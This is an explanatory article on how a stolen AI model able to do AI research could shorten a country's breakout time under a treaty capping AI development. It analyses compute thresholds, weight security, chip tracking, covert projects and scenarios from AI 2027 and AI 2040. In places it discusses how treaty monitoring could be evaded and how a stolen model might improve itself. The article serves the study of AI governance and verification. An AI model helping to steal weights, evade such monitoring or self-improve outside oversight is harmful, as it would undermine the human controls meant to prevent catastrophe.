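# Stolen AI models that can do AI research, and how quickly a country could break an AI treaty

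## Breakout time, capped AI development and what a stolen model contains

Breakout time is the time a country would need to get from what an arms-control agreement permits to what it forbids. Advocates of an international cap on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed the term from nuclear diplomacy. Under such a cap, countries would agree not to build AI beyond some level of capability, and would watch each other closely enough to notice a violation and act on it before it succeeded.

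Suppose one signatory steals the most capable model the agreement still lets anyone run, copies it to an undeclared data centre and uses it to do AI research. The country now starts from a better model than its own, and the stolen model may also find the remaining improvements faster than the country's scientists could. How much warning the other signatories could count on depends on the size of that speedup, which is an open question.

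### The nuclear precedent

Negotiators designed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran around a breakout time of about a year. This was the time Iran would need to accumulate enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the work of making the weapon. Before the deal, American officials had put it at two or three months. The deal lengthened it by limiting Iran to roughly 5,000 working centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and at most 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent; a weapon takes about 90 per cent. The United States left the deal in 2018, but negotiators of an AI treaty could use the same method, first choosing the warning time and then working out the limits that would provide it.

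That one-year figure comes roughly from dividing the remaining enrichment work by the work the centrifuges do in a month, which gives the breakout time in months. A country that stole partly enriched uranium would have less work left, so its breakout time would fall even though its centrifuges ran no faster.

Stealing an AI model can shorten breakout time in two ways. The thief starts closer to the forbidden capability and, if the model can do AI research, may also progress faster from there. Each improvement can then go into a successor that works faster still, which makes the breakout time much harder to calculate. The endpoint is also less clear than for a nuclear weapon, where the mass of uranium needed is known. Nobody can say in advance how much training, by which methods, would give an AI a particular ability. A cap might prohibit only superintelligence, or it might also prohibit much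 less capable AI that can do AI research without people. A lower cap means a shorter breakout time from any given starting point.

### What a capped regime would limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that can be used to test the theft scenario. The treaty is written for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. The paper comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft forbids any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since no one can measure how close a model is to that ability, its rules are based on computing power instead.

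| What the draft counts | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²² operations | Advance report, approved methods only, consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100 equivalents | Declared facility under monitoring |

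An operation here is one arithmetic step on a chip, and the total over a training run measures how much computation went into the model. An H100 equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's reckoning, which assumes a faster 8-bit format and chips running at half their peak speed, sixteen would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to break the ban in a reasonable time would therefore need a larger cluster, which others would have some chance of noticing.

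The limit of 10²⁴ operations is strict by mid-2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But the limit applies only to new training. Models that companies finished before the agreement could keep running in monitored data centres, however much computing power they took to train, and a thief would target one of these.

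Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for merely running them to bring superintelligence much closer. They add that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI development, governments would have to control inference (the running of finished models) as well as training. Inference is harder to control because an inspector can more easily establish that nobody is training a new model than establish what an existing one is being used for. Each month of AI progress before a treaty is signed makes the best permitted model better at research, so the treaty has to rely more on this weaker kind of control.

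The draft also leaves breakout time shorter than it could be. Scher and colleagues think a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure if governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them. They instead propose keeping the chips for permitted uses and relying on monitoring, with a power to limit annual chip production to prevent stockpiling.

A party could also break out openly, either by leaving with the twelve months' notice that the draft requires or by ceasing to comply. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) would shorten the notice to four months, roughly how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so that signatories could respond to an outsider who was catching up. In his scenario, signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, which leaves reputation as the main reason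 to comply. An open violator would have all its chips but very little time before others reacted. A stolen model would have a different value for a covert project (a secret programme in breach of the agreement), which would have more time but far fewer chips.

### Why a limit on computing power is not enough

Under a cap on training computing power, models can still improve through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that give more capability from the same computing power. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued under the cap, then after three years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft names GPT-4 as the first model to have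 passed 10²⁵ operations. Finke likewise concludes that even a training cap set below common practice would not pause AI development.

Progress also sometimes comes in jumps, which the average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving in compute, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size could undermine a threshold with little warning.

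Suppose a violator has hidden 1,000 H100 equivalents, and the forbidden capability would take 10²⁶ operations with present methods, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the chip speeds the draft assumes, the training run would last a little over three years. Methods ten times as efficient would cut it to about four months, but the violator would then spend most of the breakout time finding those methods. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain takes about two years, or about one year if a stolen model doubles the pace of research. However, the threefold pace came from a whole industry with far more than 1,000 chips. A hidden project would probably start well below that pace, with or without a stolen model.

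The draft therefore also restricts research. The restrictions cover work that would greatly improve general-purpose models or cut the computing power they need, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and no party could conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal. The checks on restricted research rely on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the skills to do it, and a model that could do the research would weaken that assumption.

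AI research requires both labour (thinking, coding and analysis) and experiment compute (the computing power used to test ideas). A stolen model can supply the labour but not the compute, and running it also takes up chips. The thief would have to divide one hidden stock of chips between running the model, testing its ideas and training the final system.

### What a weights file contains

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware, where the company that made it can't monitor its use. They can also remove its safeguards, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains for models that companies publish for download. The weights may take up terabytes, but according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent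 AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access.

A stolen model spares the thief the computing used to train it. If the maker spent 10²⁶ operations on training, the project with 1,000 hidden chips would save three years of computing. The thief can also train the model further, which takes much less computing than starting again. The draft treaty bans further training beyond 10²³ operations to prevent large modifications of older models, since many of those are already public and no treaty could recall them.

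The file leaves out most of what the maker used to produce it, including the training code, the data, the software for launching and scoring experiments, and the record of past experiments. The thief gains no chips from the theft, and without that record it might use scarce chips on ideas the maker had already tried and dropped. The model will have learned a good deal of published AI research from its training text, but it may not know its maker's unpublished methods.

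The gain from theft also depends on how good the freely available models are. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, are not far behind the best closed ones. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says that its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed models at certain tasks, including rebuilding software projects from scratch. Finke estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by around seven months. For a Chinese project, the head start from theft might therefore be about seven months of progress at the speed of an unrestricted race. A covert project with few chips could need much longer to make the same progress by itself, so seven months is probably too low an estimate of the stolen model's value.

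### How well companies guard their weights

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, grade the protection of AI models from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the world's most capable espionage agencies. Those agencies have a thousand or more staff and can run operations for years in which they hack, recruit insiders and tamper with hardware. The magazine AI Frontiers concluded in 2025 that keeping such an attacker out would take stronger security than AI research had ever had. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, told the magazine that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract its weights. A rival can also imitate a model by training another on its answers, a technique called distillation, though this produces only an approximation of the original.

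The incidents reported since then mostly involve code and documents. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in the Indian Express, reports that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached that repository. In October the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Another security start-up said it had got into Anthropic's internal chat channels, where staff discussed sensitive model details; Anthropic described the data as business contacts and basic account records. In January a jury had already convicted a former Google employee of stealing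 thousands of pages on the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

None of these cases is known to have involved weights. OpenAI says it keeps weights out of the shared repository and holds its most sensitive work under strict access controls. According to one of Reuters' sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. Weights have leaked before. Meta's first LLaMA model spread online in 2023 soon after the company gave it to approved researchers. But as of late November 2026, no developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. That is weak reassurance, since a thief would keep quiet and a victim might not know. The known breaches also exposed the kind of material that a weights file lacks. A state that could reach the better-guarded weights could probably also take much of the code and many of the research notes,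 which would put it in a stronger position than a thief with only the weights.

### What governments have agreed so far

No binding cap on AI development exists. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. That month the United States and China also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue aims to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

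Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The result on AI was an understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that this would not affect the two countries' competition for supremacy in AI. Three days before the meeting, the US had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

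Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and incident channels much like those now under discussion. Meanwhile, companies keep training better models. Unless a later cap also withdrew those models from use, a violator would gain the most by stealing the best one.

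## The case that a stolen AI researcher makes breakout fast

The case for a fast breakout depends on what a model does after it is stolen. The argument has four premises, and skeptics don't all doubt the same ones.

1. The best model an agreement permits can already do much of AI research. Sceptics reply that a model can do well on research tests and still speed up a real laboratory very little.
2. Anyone who has the weights can run many copies of the model at once. Each copy needs chips, though, so people disagree about how much work a thief with few chips could get.
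3. Each improvement makes the next one come sooner. This fails if research needs more experiments than the thief can run, or if useful ideas get harder to find faster than models get better at finding them.
4. The forbidden capability is close enough to the permitted level that the thief would reach it before anyone intervened. That depends on where the cap lies and on how quickly other governments would notice and respond.

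If all four hold, the thief starts close to the point where AI progress speeds up sharply, and it can use the stolen model to do research without having to recruit a research staff.

The first premise has some support. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that a system from the start-up Intology beat the human baseline at improving open-weight models, though only with huge amounts of computing power. A thief would want a stolen model to do similar work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cautions that benchmarks of this kind may not reflect how much real research AI has automated.

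*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) proposes a stricter test. It counts most of a company's research as automated if giving up its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. A thief who stole the model behind those agents, and could run it at the same scale, would gain at least the work of half a leading laboratory's engineers and researchers.

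### Why the last stretch could be the quickest

Researchers already use each new model to help build its successor, so better models speed up research. If that continues, going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60 to 80 per cent. A harmless model can then still be too close to that capability, because a violator who starts from it could get there before anyone notices. Negotiators who accept this reasoning would set the cap according to how long a violator would need to get from the cap to the dangerous capability, much as earlier negotiators did with Iran's uranium.

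Suppose the stretch from 60 to 80 per cent takes a year and research then runs twice as fast, so that the last stretch takes six months. Breakout would take 18 months from a cap at 60 per cent, but only six from a cap at 80 per cent. Raising the cap therefore cuts the breakout time by two-thirds, compared with half if research had continued at a constant pace.

Breakout time also depends on chips, so an agreement that permits a stronger model might compensate by halving the number of chips any one party may hold. The right cap on model capability can also change after the parties sign. If a leaked method makes training 20 per cent more efficient, every party is closer to the forbidden capability, even though no permitted model has changed. Restoring the old breakout time could then mean withdrawing models that the agreement used to allow.

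The percentages only illustrate the claim that help from better models grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Researchers who study this use *r* for the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles.

Ignoring experiments, suppose models do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling of efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. Each doubling takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes six months, the next three would take about four, three and two months. If *r* is 0.5, they would take one, two and four years.

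Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the evidence suggests that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and that much more advanced systems might follow within months even without more computing power. But according to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimates of *r* for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) have margins of error wide enough to include values above and below 1. The data are also poor. For instance, counts of published papers miss ideas that companies take from academic work or other fields. So the third premise is plausible but unproven, and a thief who had to ration experiments would find it harder to keep accelerating.

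### What a covert project would no longer need

For now, a country that wants to do forbidden research in secret needs some of the few people who can do it, and other governments can find out who they are, interview them and notice when they disappear from public view. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that this changes if models become good enough at research before an agreement is signed. Most AI research needs both human experts and compute until models reach that point, and only compute afterwards.

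Automation would also make a ban a weaker deterrent. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would cut the worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because researchers would fear prison and disgrace and investors would stay away. He calls the figure speculative, and it depends on people being unwilling to take part. A project that runs thousands of copies of a model needs to recruit far fewer people, so there are also fewer who might reveal it. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective ways to find covert projects, and both would work less well against a small staff.

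A violator would still need unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model. Since a well-resourced state could probably steal the weights, the chips would be the main obstacle. An agreement could instead try to ensure that no permitted model is worth stealing for this purpose. Scher describes one such rule, which would limit code to 5 per cent of a new model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove that a thief couldn't get more out of it. The rule would also come too late for capable models that companies had already trained.

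A country that stole the model would need slightly more than compute. It would need people to build and run the secret data centre, and if it stole only the weights, it would have to rebuild the software for running experiments. But the model could probably write much of that software, and the skills needed to run a data centre are far more common than those of a frontier researcher.

Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen model could become more dangerous after the theft by improving itself or other systems, and that thieves could use it to build more powerful AI without first assembling a talented human workforce. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors work at Chinese and Western institutions. A model might improve by finding better algorithms, which make it better at finding further ones, or by producing training data, learning from it and then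 producing better data. The authors call both ideas speculative and are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement.

They recommend that companies be able to resist the best-resourced attackers by the time AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, with little compute and little human help. "Quickly" means within about a year, and "little human help" means a handful of people with generic technical skills, both of which would suit a covert project. But "little compute" means anything below a hundred times what frontier developers use for training. If a frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit is 10²⁸, which would take 1,000 hidden H100s more than 300 years. A model could therefore meet this definition in a large company's data centres but still leave a thief with a small hidden cluster far from breakout.

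### When both sides hold the same model

A thief with a large share of the world's chips is in a better position. Suppose country X has a model that can do about 90 per cent of AI research tasks. Using all its chips, X would need around four months to train a significantly better successor and another four to reach something close to superintelligence. X is 80 per cent confident that each step would take between two and eight months. Country Y knows less about X's work and thinks each step could take anywhere from one to 16 months.

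Now Y steals the weights. It has a fifth as much compute as X, so if progress is proportional to compute, each step takes Y 20 months and the two together take 40. Without the theft, Y would have spent about 18 months building a model as good, for a total of 58. X is less sure about Y than about itself and thinks Y might need as little as five months per step. If both steps went that well, Y would finish in 10 months with the stolen model. Building its own model first would take at least a year, bringing the total to at least 22 months.

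| | Y has stolen the weights | Y has to build its own model |
|---|---|---|
| Y's expected time to superintelligence | 40 months | 58 months |
| Earliest date X has reason to fear | 10 months | 22 months |
| X's expected time with all its chips | 8 months | 8 months |
| X's expected time with half its chips on safety work | 16 months | 16 months |

Without the theft, X could use half its chips to make the new system safe and still expect to finish six months before the earliest date it fears Y could finish. It would also have longer to negotiate. If X used half its chips for safety after the theft, it would expect to finish six months after that date, so it has a strong reason to use all of them to finish sooner.

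Y also has a reason to hurry. It expects to need 40 months but might need only 20, while X, as far as Y can tell, might need anywhere from two to 32. Each side can imagine either winning or losing, even though X is well ahead on the central estimates. If their leaders believe that losing would be almost as bad as human extinction, even a small chance of losing may be enough to make them rush.

The ranges probably exaggerate Y's chances of overtaking X, since much of the uncertainty is about how hard the steps are, and harder steps would slow both countries. Y could overtake X only through a difference between the two countries, such as a better method or chips that X did not know about. Intelligence services might reduce the uncertainty about such differences, but X could never rule them out.

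Theft might also calm the race. A country that holds its rival's model knows how good that model is, whereas one that can only guess may assume the worst. Countries have built nuclear weapons for the same reason. Each builds more because it fears the other may be ahead, then takes the other's buildup as confirmation. A developer might also see less point in rushing if its rivals could copy the result almost at once. But unlike a count of a rival's missiles, a stolen model gives the thief the rival's ability as well as knowledge of it, and the thief can use that ability to build the next model. Inspections could provide the knowledge alone, if X could prove that it was showing inspectors its best model.

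With an agreement in place, X would instead have stopped at the permitted level. If X then learned of the theft, it might decide that the agreement no longer held and resume its own work. X would be only eight months from superintelligence, which the agreement forbids, while Y would be 40 months away. X could therefore get there first, even though it had kept to the agreement until it learned of the theft.

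The example is less helpful for judging a covert project. If progress is again assumed to be proportional to compute, a thief with a hundredth of X's chips would need 800 months, or about 67 years. A small hidden project could break out quickly only if having fewer chips slowed research much less than proportionally.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an invented American company called OpenBrain develops Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. China, which has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, steals the model's weights in February 2027. OpenBrain notices, and the American president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but they do no serious immediate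 damage. DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running to speed up its own research.

A treaty violator would have to decide when to steal a model, as Chinese leaders do in the scenario. In 2026 they consider stealing an earlier model, Agent-1, which would raise their research speed by nearly 50 per cent. But they expect OpenBrain to detect the theft and tighten its security, so they may get only one chance, and a later model would be worth more. If a treaty's cap held, the permitted models would stop improving and a thief would have little reason to wait. The risk of theft might then be highest in the weeks just before or after an agreement takes effect, while its security rules are not yet in force.

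None of this is evidence that such a theft would happen or would work. The scenario is the AI Futures Project's best guess, and the group describes its forecast as much less grounded after 2026, when the theft takes place. The group has run more than 30 tabletop exercises in which participants play governments and companies. According to its *About Us* page, these begin in April 2027 with China already holding the stolen weights, because that is the last moment in the scenario that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The exercises can show how people might react to a theft but not how likely one is. In a second scenario on the group's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, which repeats the assumption without supporting it.

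AI 2027's assumptions about research speed are more useful here. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a newer model, Agent-3, which together do as much coding as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Yet OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. AI 2027 attributes the gap to bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding. Even one of the most prominent forecasts of rapid progress therefore assumes that research speeds up much less than labour increases.

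### Ten times the labour or ten times the progress

People who say a model makes AI research "ten times faster" can mean two things. They may mean that it adds as much labour as if every researcher worked ten times faster, or that AI methods improve ten times faster, which also requires experiments to keep up. A model can provide that much labour while methods improve much less than ten times faster.

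Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines the first meaning carefully in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024). A tenfold labour acceleration is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run ten times faster, when the company spends as much on running the AI as on salaries. To estimate the effect on AI progress as a whole, he assumes that software accounts for two-fifths of it. The rest comes mainly from larger amounts of computing power, which faster researchers do not provide. This gives

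overall speed = 0.4 × *s* + 0.6,

where *s* is how many times faster software improves. If ten times the labour made software improve ten times faster, overall progress would be 4.6 times as fast. Greenblatt expects a shortage of computing power to hold the researchers back and guesses about 3.2, which implies that *s* is around 6.5. He also considers it reasonable to start from the square root of the labour increase. That would put *s* at 3.2 and overall progress at only 1.9 times the normal speed.

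A covert project may not be able to add to its stock of chips, so *s* matters more than the overall speed. The table applies the different readings to a year of algorithmic progress.

| What "ten times" means | Speed of algorithmic progress (*s*) | Time for a year's worth |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is ten times faster | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Labour is ten times larger, Greenblatt's main guess | 6.5 | 8 weeks |
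| Labour is ten times larger, square-root rule | 3.2 | 16 weeks |

The difference between five and 16 weeks could matter a great deal to governments trying to respond. It also affects how well companies need to guard their weights, since a model that only adds labour is worth less to a thief who lacks chips for experiments.

All three rows describe a company that already has a full research staff and plenty of chips. A covert project would have neither, so its multiplier could be larger. If a hidden team of five gained the labour of 500 people, its labour would grow a hundredfold, but it might still progress more slowly than an ordinary AI company. An estimate of breakout time therefore needs the thief's actual rate of progress, which a multiplier from the company that built the model doesn't provide.

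Counting labour could also understate a stolen model's value. One commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that companies use existing models to generate training data and to grade new models' answers, at a volume no human staff could match. Greenblatt replied that his measure covers only work that employees would otherwise do. If data made by models is the main route to better ones, a thief could gain a great deal even from a model that was a mediocre researcher. But producing the data and training on it would use the same scarce chips.

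## The case that limited computing power keeps a thief slow

A thief can easily make more copies of a stolen model's weights, and an algorithm spreads as soon as someone explains it. Chips, however, have to be manufactured, and only a few factories can make ones good enough for advanced AI. People who expect a thief to stay slow accept that weights and algorithms may leak. They argue that if inspectors account for nearly all the world's chips, a covert project has to do everything on the few it managed to hide, however good its stolen model is.

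Running the stolen model would use some of the thief's chips, leaving fewer for experiments. Researchers disagree about how well extra thinking can make up for fewer experiments, but on this view it can't make up for a shortage of a hundredfold or more.

### A plan that relies on tracking chips

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* turns this argument into a detailed plan, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. It had previously written *AI 2027*, the scenario in which China steals Agent-2. Plan A came out in July 2026, and Axios' *First look* (2026) summarized its advice as "slow everything down".

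Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, how the two countries would find the chips. Only a few companies design or make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend on one of the two, so inspectors can follow new chips from the factory. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records should lead inspectors to many of the others. By the plan's estimate, governments could find 98.5 per cent of the chips this way. They would then move these chips to declared sites where each country could check what the other was computing.

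MIRI's draft treaty would hold new training below a fixed limit. Under Plan A, the two countries would instead raise a capability ceiling together during the early 2030s. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to build superintelligence safely. Theft would therefore become more valuable for years after the deal begins, as the best model available to steal improves.

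### How long the hidden chips would take

In one branch of the scenario, a covert Chinese project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029 and uses roughly half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 of the computing power that the world uses for AI research, which is the main reason the authors expect it to be slow.

The hidden stock could be larger. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes an estimate from the plan's supplement on covert projects. According to the supplement, China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power if it began a year before the deal. This 80 per cent interval assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently but never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. If there were 200 million chips in the world, China could divert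 200,000 to 2.8 million of them. The commenter gives the median as 1.5 million, three times the hidden stock in the scenario, though someone pointed out in reply that this figure does not allow for later detection.

To turn a shortage of chips into a delay, the authors estimate that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing run of AI progress) six times slower. Their 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8. If the same rule held for larger cuts, then

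slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ *k*),

where *k* is how many times fewer chips the project has. For *k* = 200 the slowdown is about 62. The authors call their analysis of covert projects a current best guess and say that members of the team had different intuitions about it.

The scenario's dates imply a smaller slowdown. Alexander reports that a covert project would need "north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. A commenter on *AI 2040* worked out from the scenario that the project would reach superintelligence around 2044, even though the 2030 pause came only about a year before an unrestricted race would have reached it. The commenter asked how one year's work could take more than ten years. An author answered that progress depends heavily on computing power, and the project would have very little of it.

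Hidden chips also wear out. Another commenter believes that most fail after about five years of use, which would leave a ten-year project with few working chips unless it could smuggle in replacements. Running the chips less would make them last longer but slow the research further.

A passage quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog puts the covert project's chance of victory below 10 per cent in this scenario and concludes that the attempt would not be worth making. To win, the project must both progress fast enough and stay hidden, so the figure doesn't show how likely the project would be to succeed if it went undetected. The reader objects that China might gain even from a failed project, since signing the deal would slow the United States. A government might also accept a 5 or 10 per cent chance if it expected victory to bring lasting military dominance and discovery to bring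 only sanctions.

### What to compare 500,000 chips with

The covert project's half a million chips would be only a quarter of one per cent of the expected total for 2029, but on a rough estimate they would have half the computing power of the world's largest data centre in 2026. Suppose that data centre draws about 950 megawatts. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so that much power would run about 680,000 H100s. If newer chips do one and a half times as much computing per watt, the site would have as much computing power as about a million H100s.

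A state could easily afford half a million H100 chips. *How big could an AI Manhattan project get*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the H100's performance at about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, which implies a price of around $45,000 a chip. Half a million would cost about $22 billion. The Manhattan Project at its peak took 0.4 per cent of American GDP, and the same share today would be about $122 billion.

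At the chip speeds MIRI's draft assumes, the hidden stock of chips would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 34 minutes. It could complete a 10²⁶-operation training run in a little over two days, while a project with 1,000 chips would need three years. A project with the hidden stock would be short of chips only compared with the industry of 2029.

The table applies the authors' rule to three comparisons. The company in the second row is invented.

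| What the hidden 500,000 are compared with | H100 equivalents | Time the covert project needs to match one year's progress (range) |
|---|---|---|
| All chips in AI research, start of 2029 | 100 million | 62 years (18 to 120) |
| One company with a fifth of those chips | 20 million | 18 years (7 to 28) |
| Largest data centre of 2026 (assumed size) | 1 million | 1.7 years (1.5 to 1.9) |

The delay in the first row is probably too long, because rival companies repeat much of one another's work. The second row is closer to the "north of a decade" in Alexander's account. A year's research with a million chips would achieve much less than a year with 20 million, so the third row does not mean that the project could reach superintelligence in under two years. All the ranges are extrapolations from an estimate for a tenfold gap.

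How to judge the size of a violator's hidden chip stock depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. If governments mainly fear that a violator will overtake them, they should compare its chips with everyone else's. Plan A does well by this measure. Its legal stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and a hundredfold again by 2040, so a covert project that can't add chips falls ever further behind. If governments fear that someone will build superintelligence at all, they should compare the hidden stock with the computing power the remaining work needs, because the chips in legal data centres make no difference to how soon a covert project gets there.

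The relative measure would also be much less reassuring under a full halt. One of the plan's authors considers a world that has dismantled its chip industry while a covert project keeps 100,000 chips. Such a project would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but it might gain a lot in this world. By 2040 it might have made its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody ahead of it. The author adds that the outcome is not obvious.

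### Why the plan adds chips instead of algorithms

Under Plan A, legal AI improves mainly through more computing power rather than better methods. A better method would help every covert project that learned of it, while a new chip in an inspected data centre helps only the legal project. A commenter on *AI 2040* compares this to older controls, pointing out that American export rules in the 1990s failed to contain cryptography, which is information, whereas inspectors can verify stocks of nuclear material.

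If algorithms kept improving at their old pace, they would quickly make up for a covert project's shortage of chips. MIRI's draft relies on a threefold yearly gain, which would cut the computing needed for a given capability 243-fold in five years. A project with one two-hundredth of the world's research chips could then train in 2034 what would have taken all of them in 2029, provided it learned of the new methods.

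Plan A would make those methods easy to learn. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* compares four ways of handling research secrets and recommends total transparency, the only one it rates as giving algorithms no protection against the most capable spies. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a system in which everyone can see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs. Most of this material is not in a weights file, but a thief in Plan A's world could read it without stealing anything, and would be missing only the weights and the chips.

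The paper predicts that openness will slow research down, because a company that must publish its discoveries can't profit much from them. It calls this "a feature, not a bug". But researchers also like to publish, and a company that let them might attract better ones. When an interviewer raised this with one of the paper's authors, he agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

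Regulation of this kind would be hard to enforce. In one commenter's hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about training data that supposedly makes its AI more pleasant to use, but the model also seems slightly smarter. By the time the understaffed American regulator raises the matter, European and American companies have copied the technique, and no head of government wants a crisis over it. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half the old pace, the 243-fold gain would take ten years instead of five, which is about how long Plan A is supposed to last.

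The plan is meant to steer companies towards advances that a covert project couldn't use. Some methods work well only at very large scale, and others depend on particular hardware or on huge collections of training exercises. Such methods would help a legal developer with millions of chips much more than a thief with 500,000. The plan still lists as open questions how to encourage them and how far limits on large experiments would slow research.

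Someone might also find a way to build superintelligence with far less computing power. One commenter uses the rough estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip. On that estimate, 500,000 chips could run half a million artificial minds if those minds were as efficient as a brain. Nobody knows how to make them that efficient, and estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. Still, a thief's need for so many chips depends on present methods, and could shrink if those methods changed. Another commenter proposes that the plan treat any sign that the best AI needs much less hardware as its main alarm.

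### When the deal begins, and whether the weights stay put

Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, concedes that covert projects would be much more worrying if a deal began deep into the intelligence explosion, for example once companies had an automated coder (an AI that can do the engineering work of AI research without people). The scenario's deal begins a year before that point, and he thinks the outlook with that timing is very good, though an earlier start would make it even better.

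The second row of the table shows why the date of the deal matters. If a leading company still needed a year to reach superintelligence when the deal began, the covert project would need about 18 years. If the company needed only three more months, the project would need between two and seven years. A late deal can therefore leave a short breakout time even if it controls nearly all the chips.

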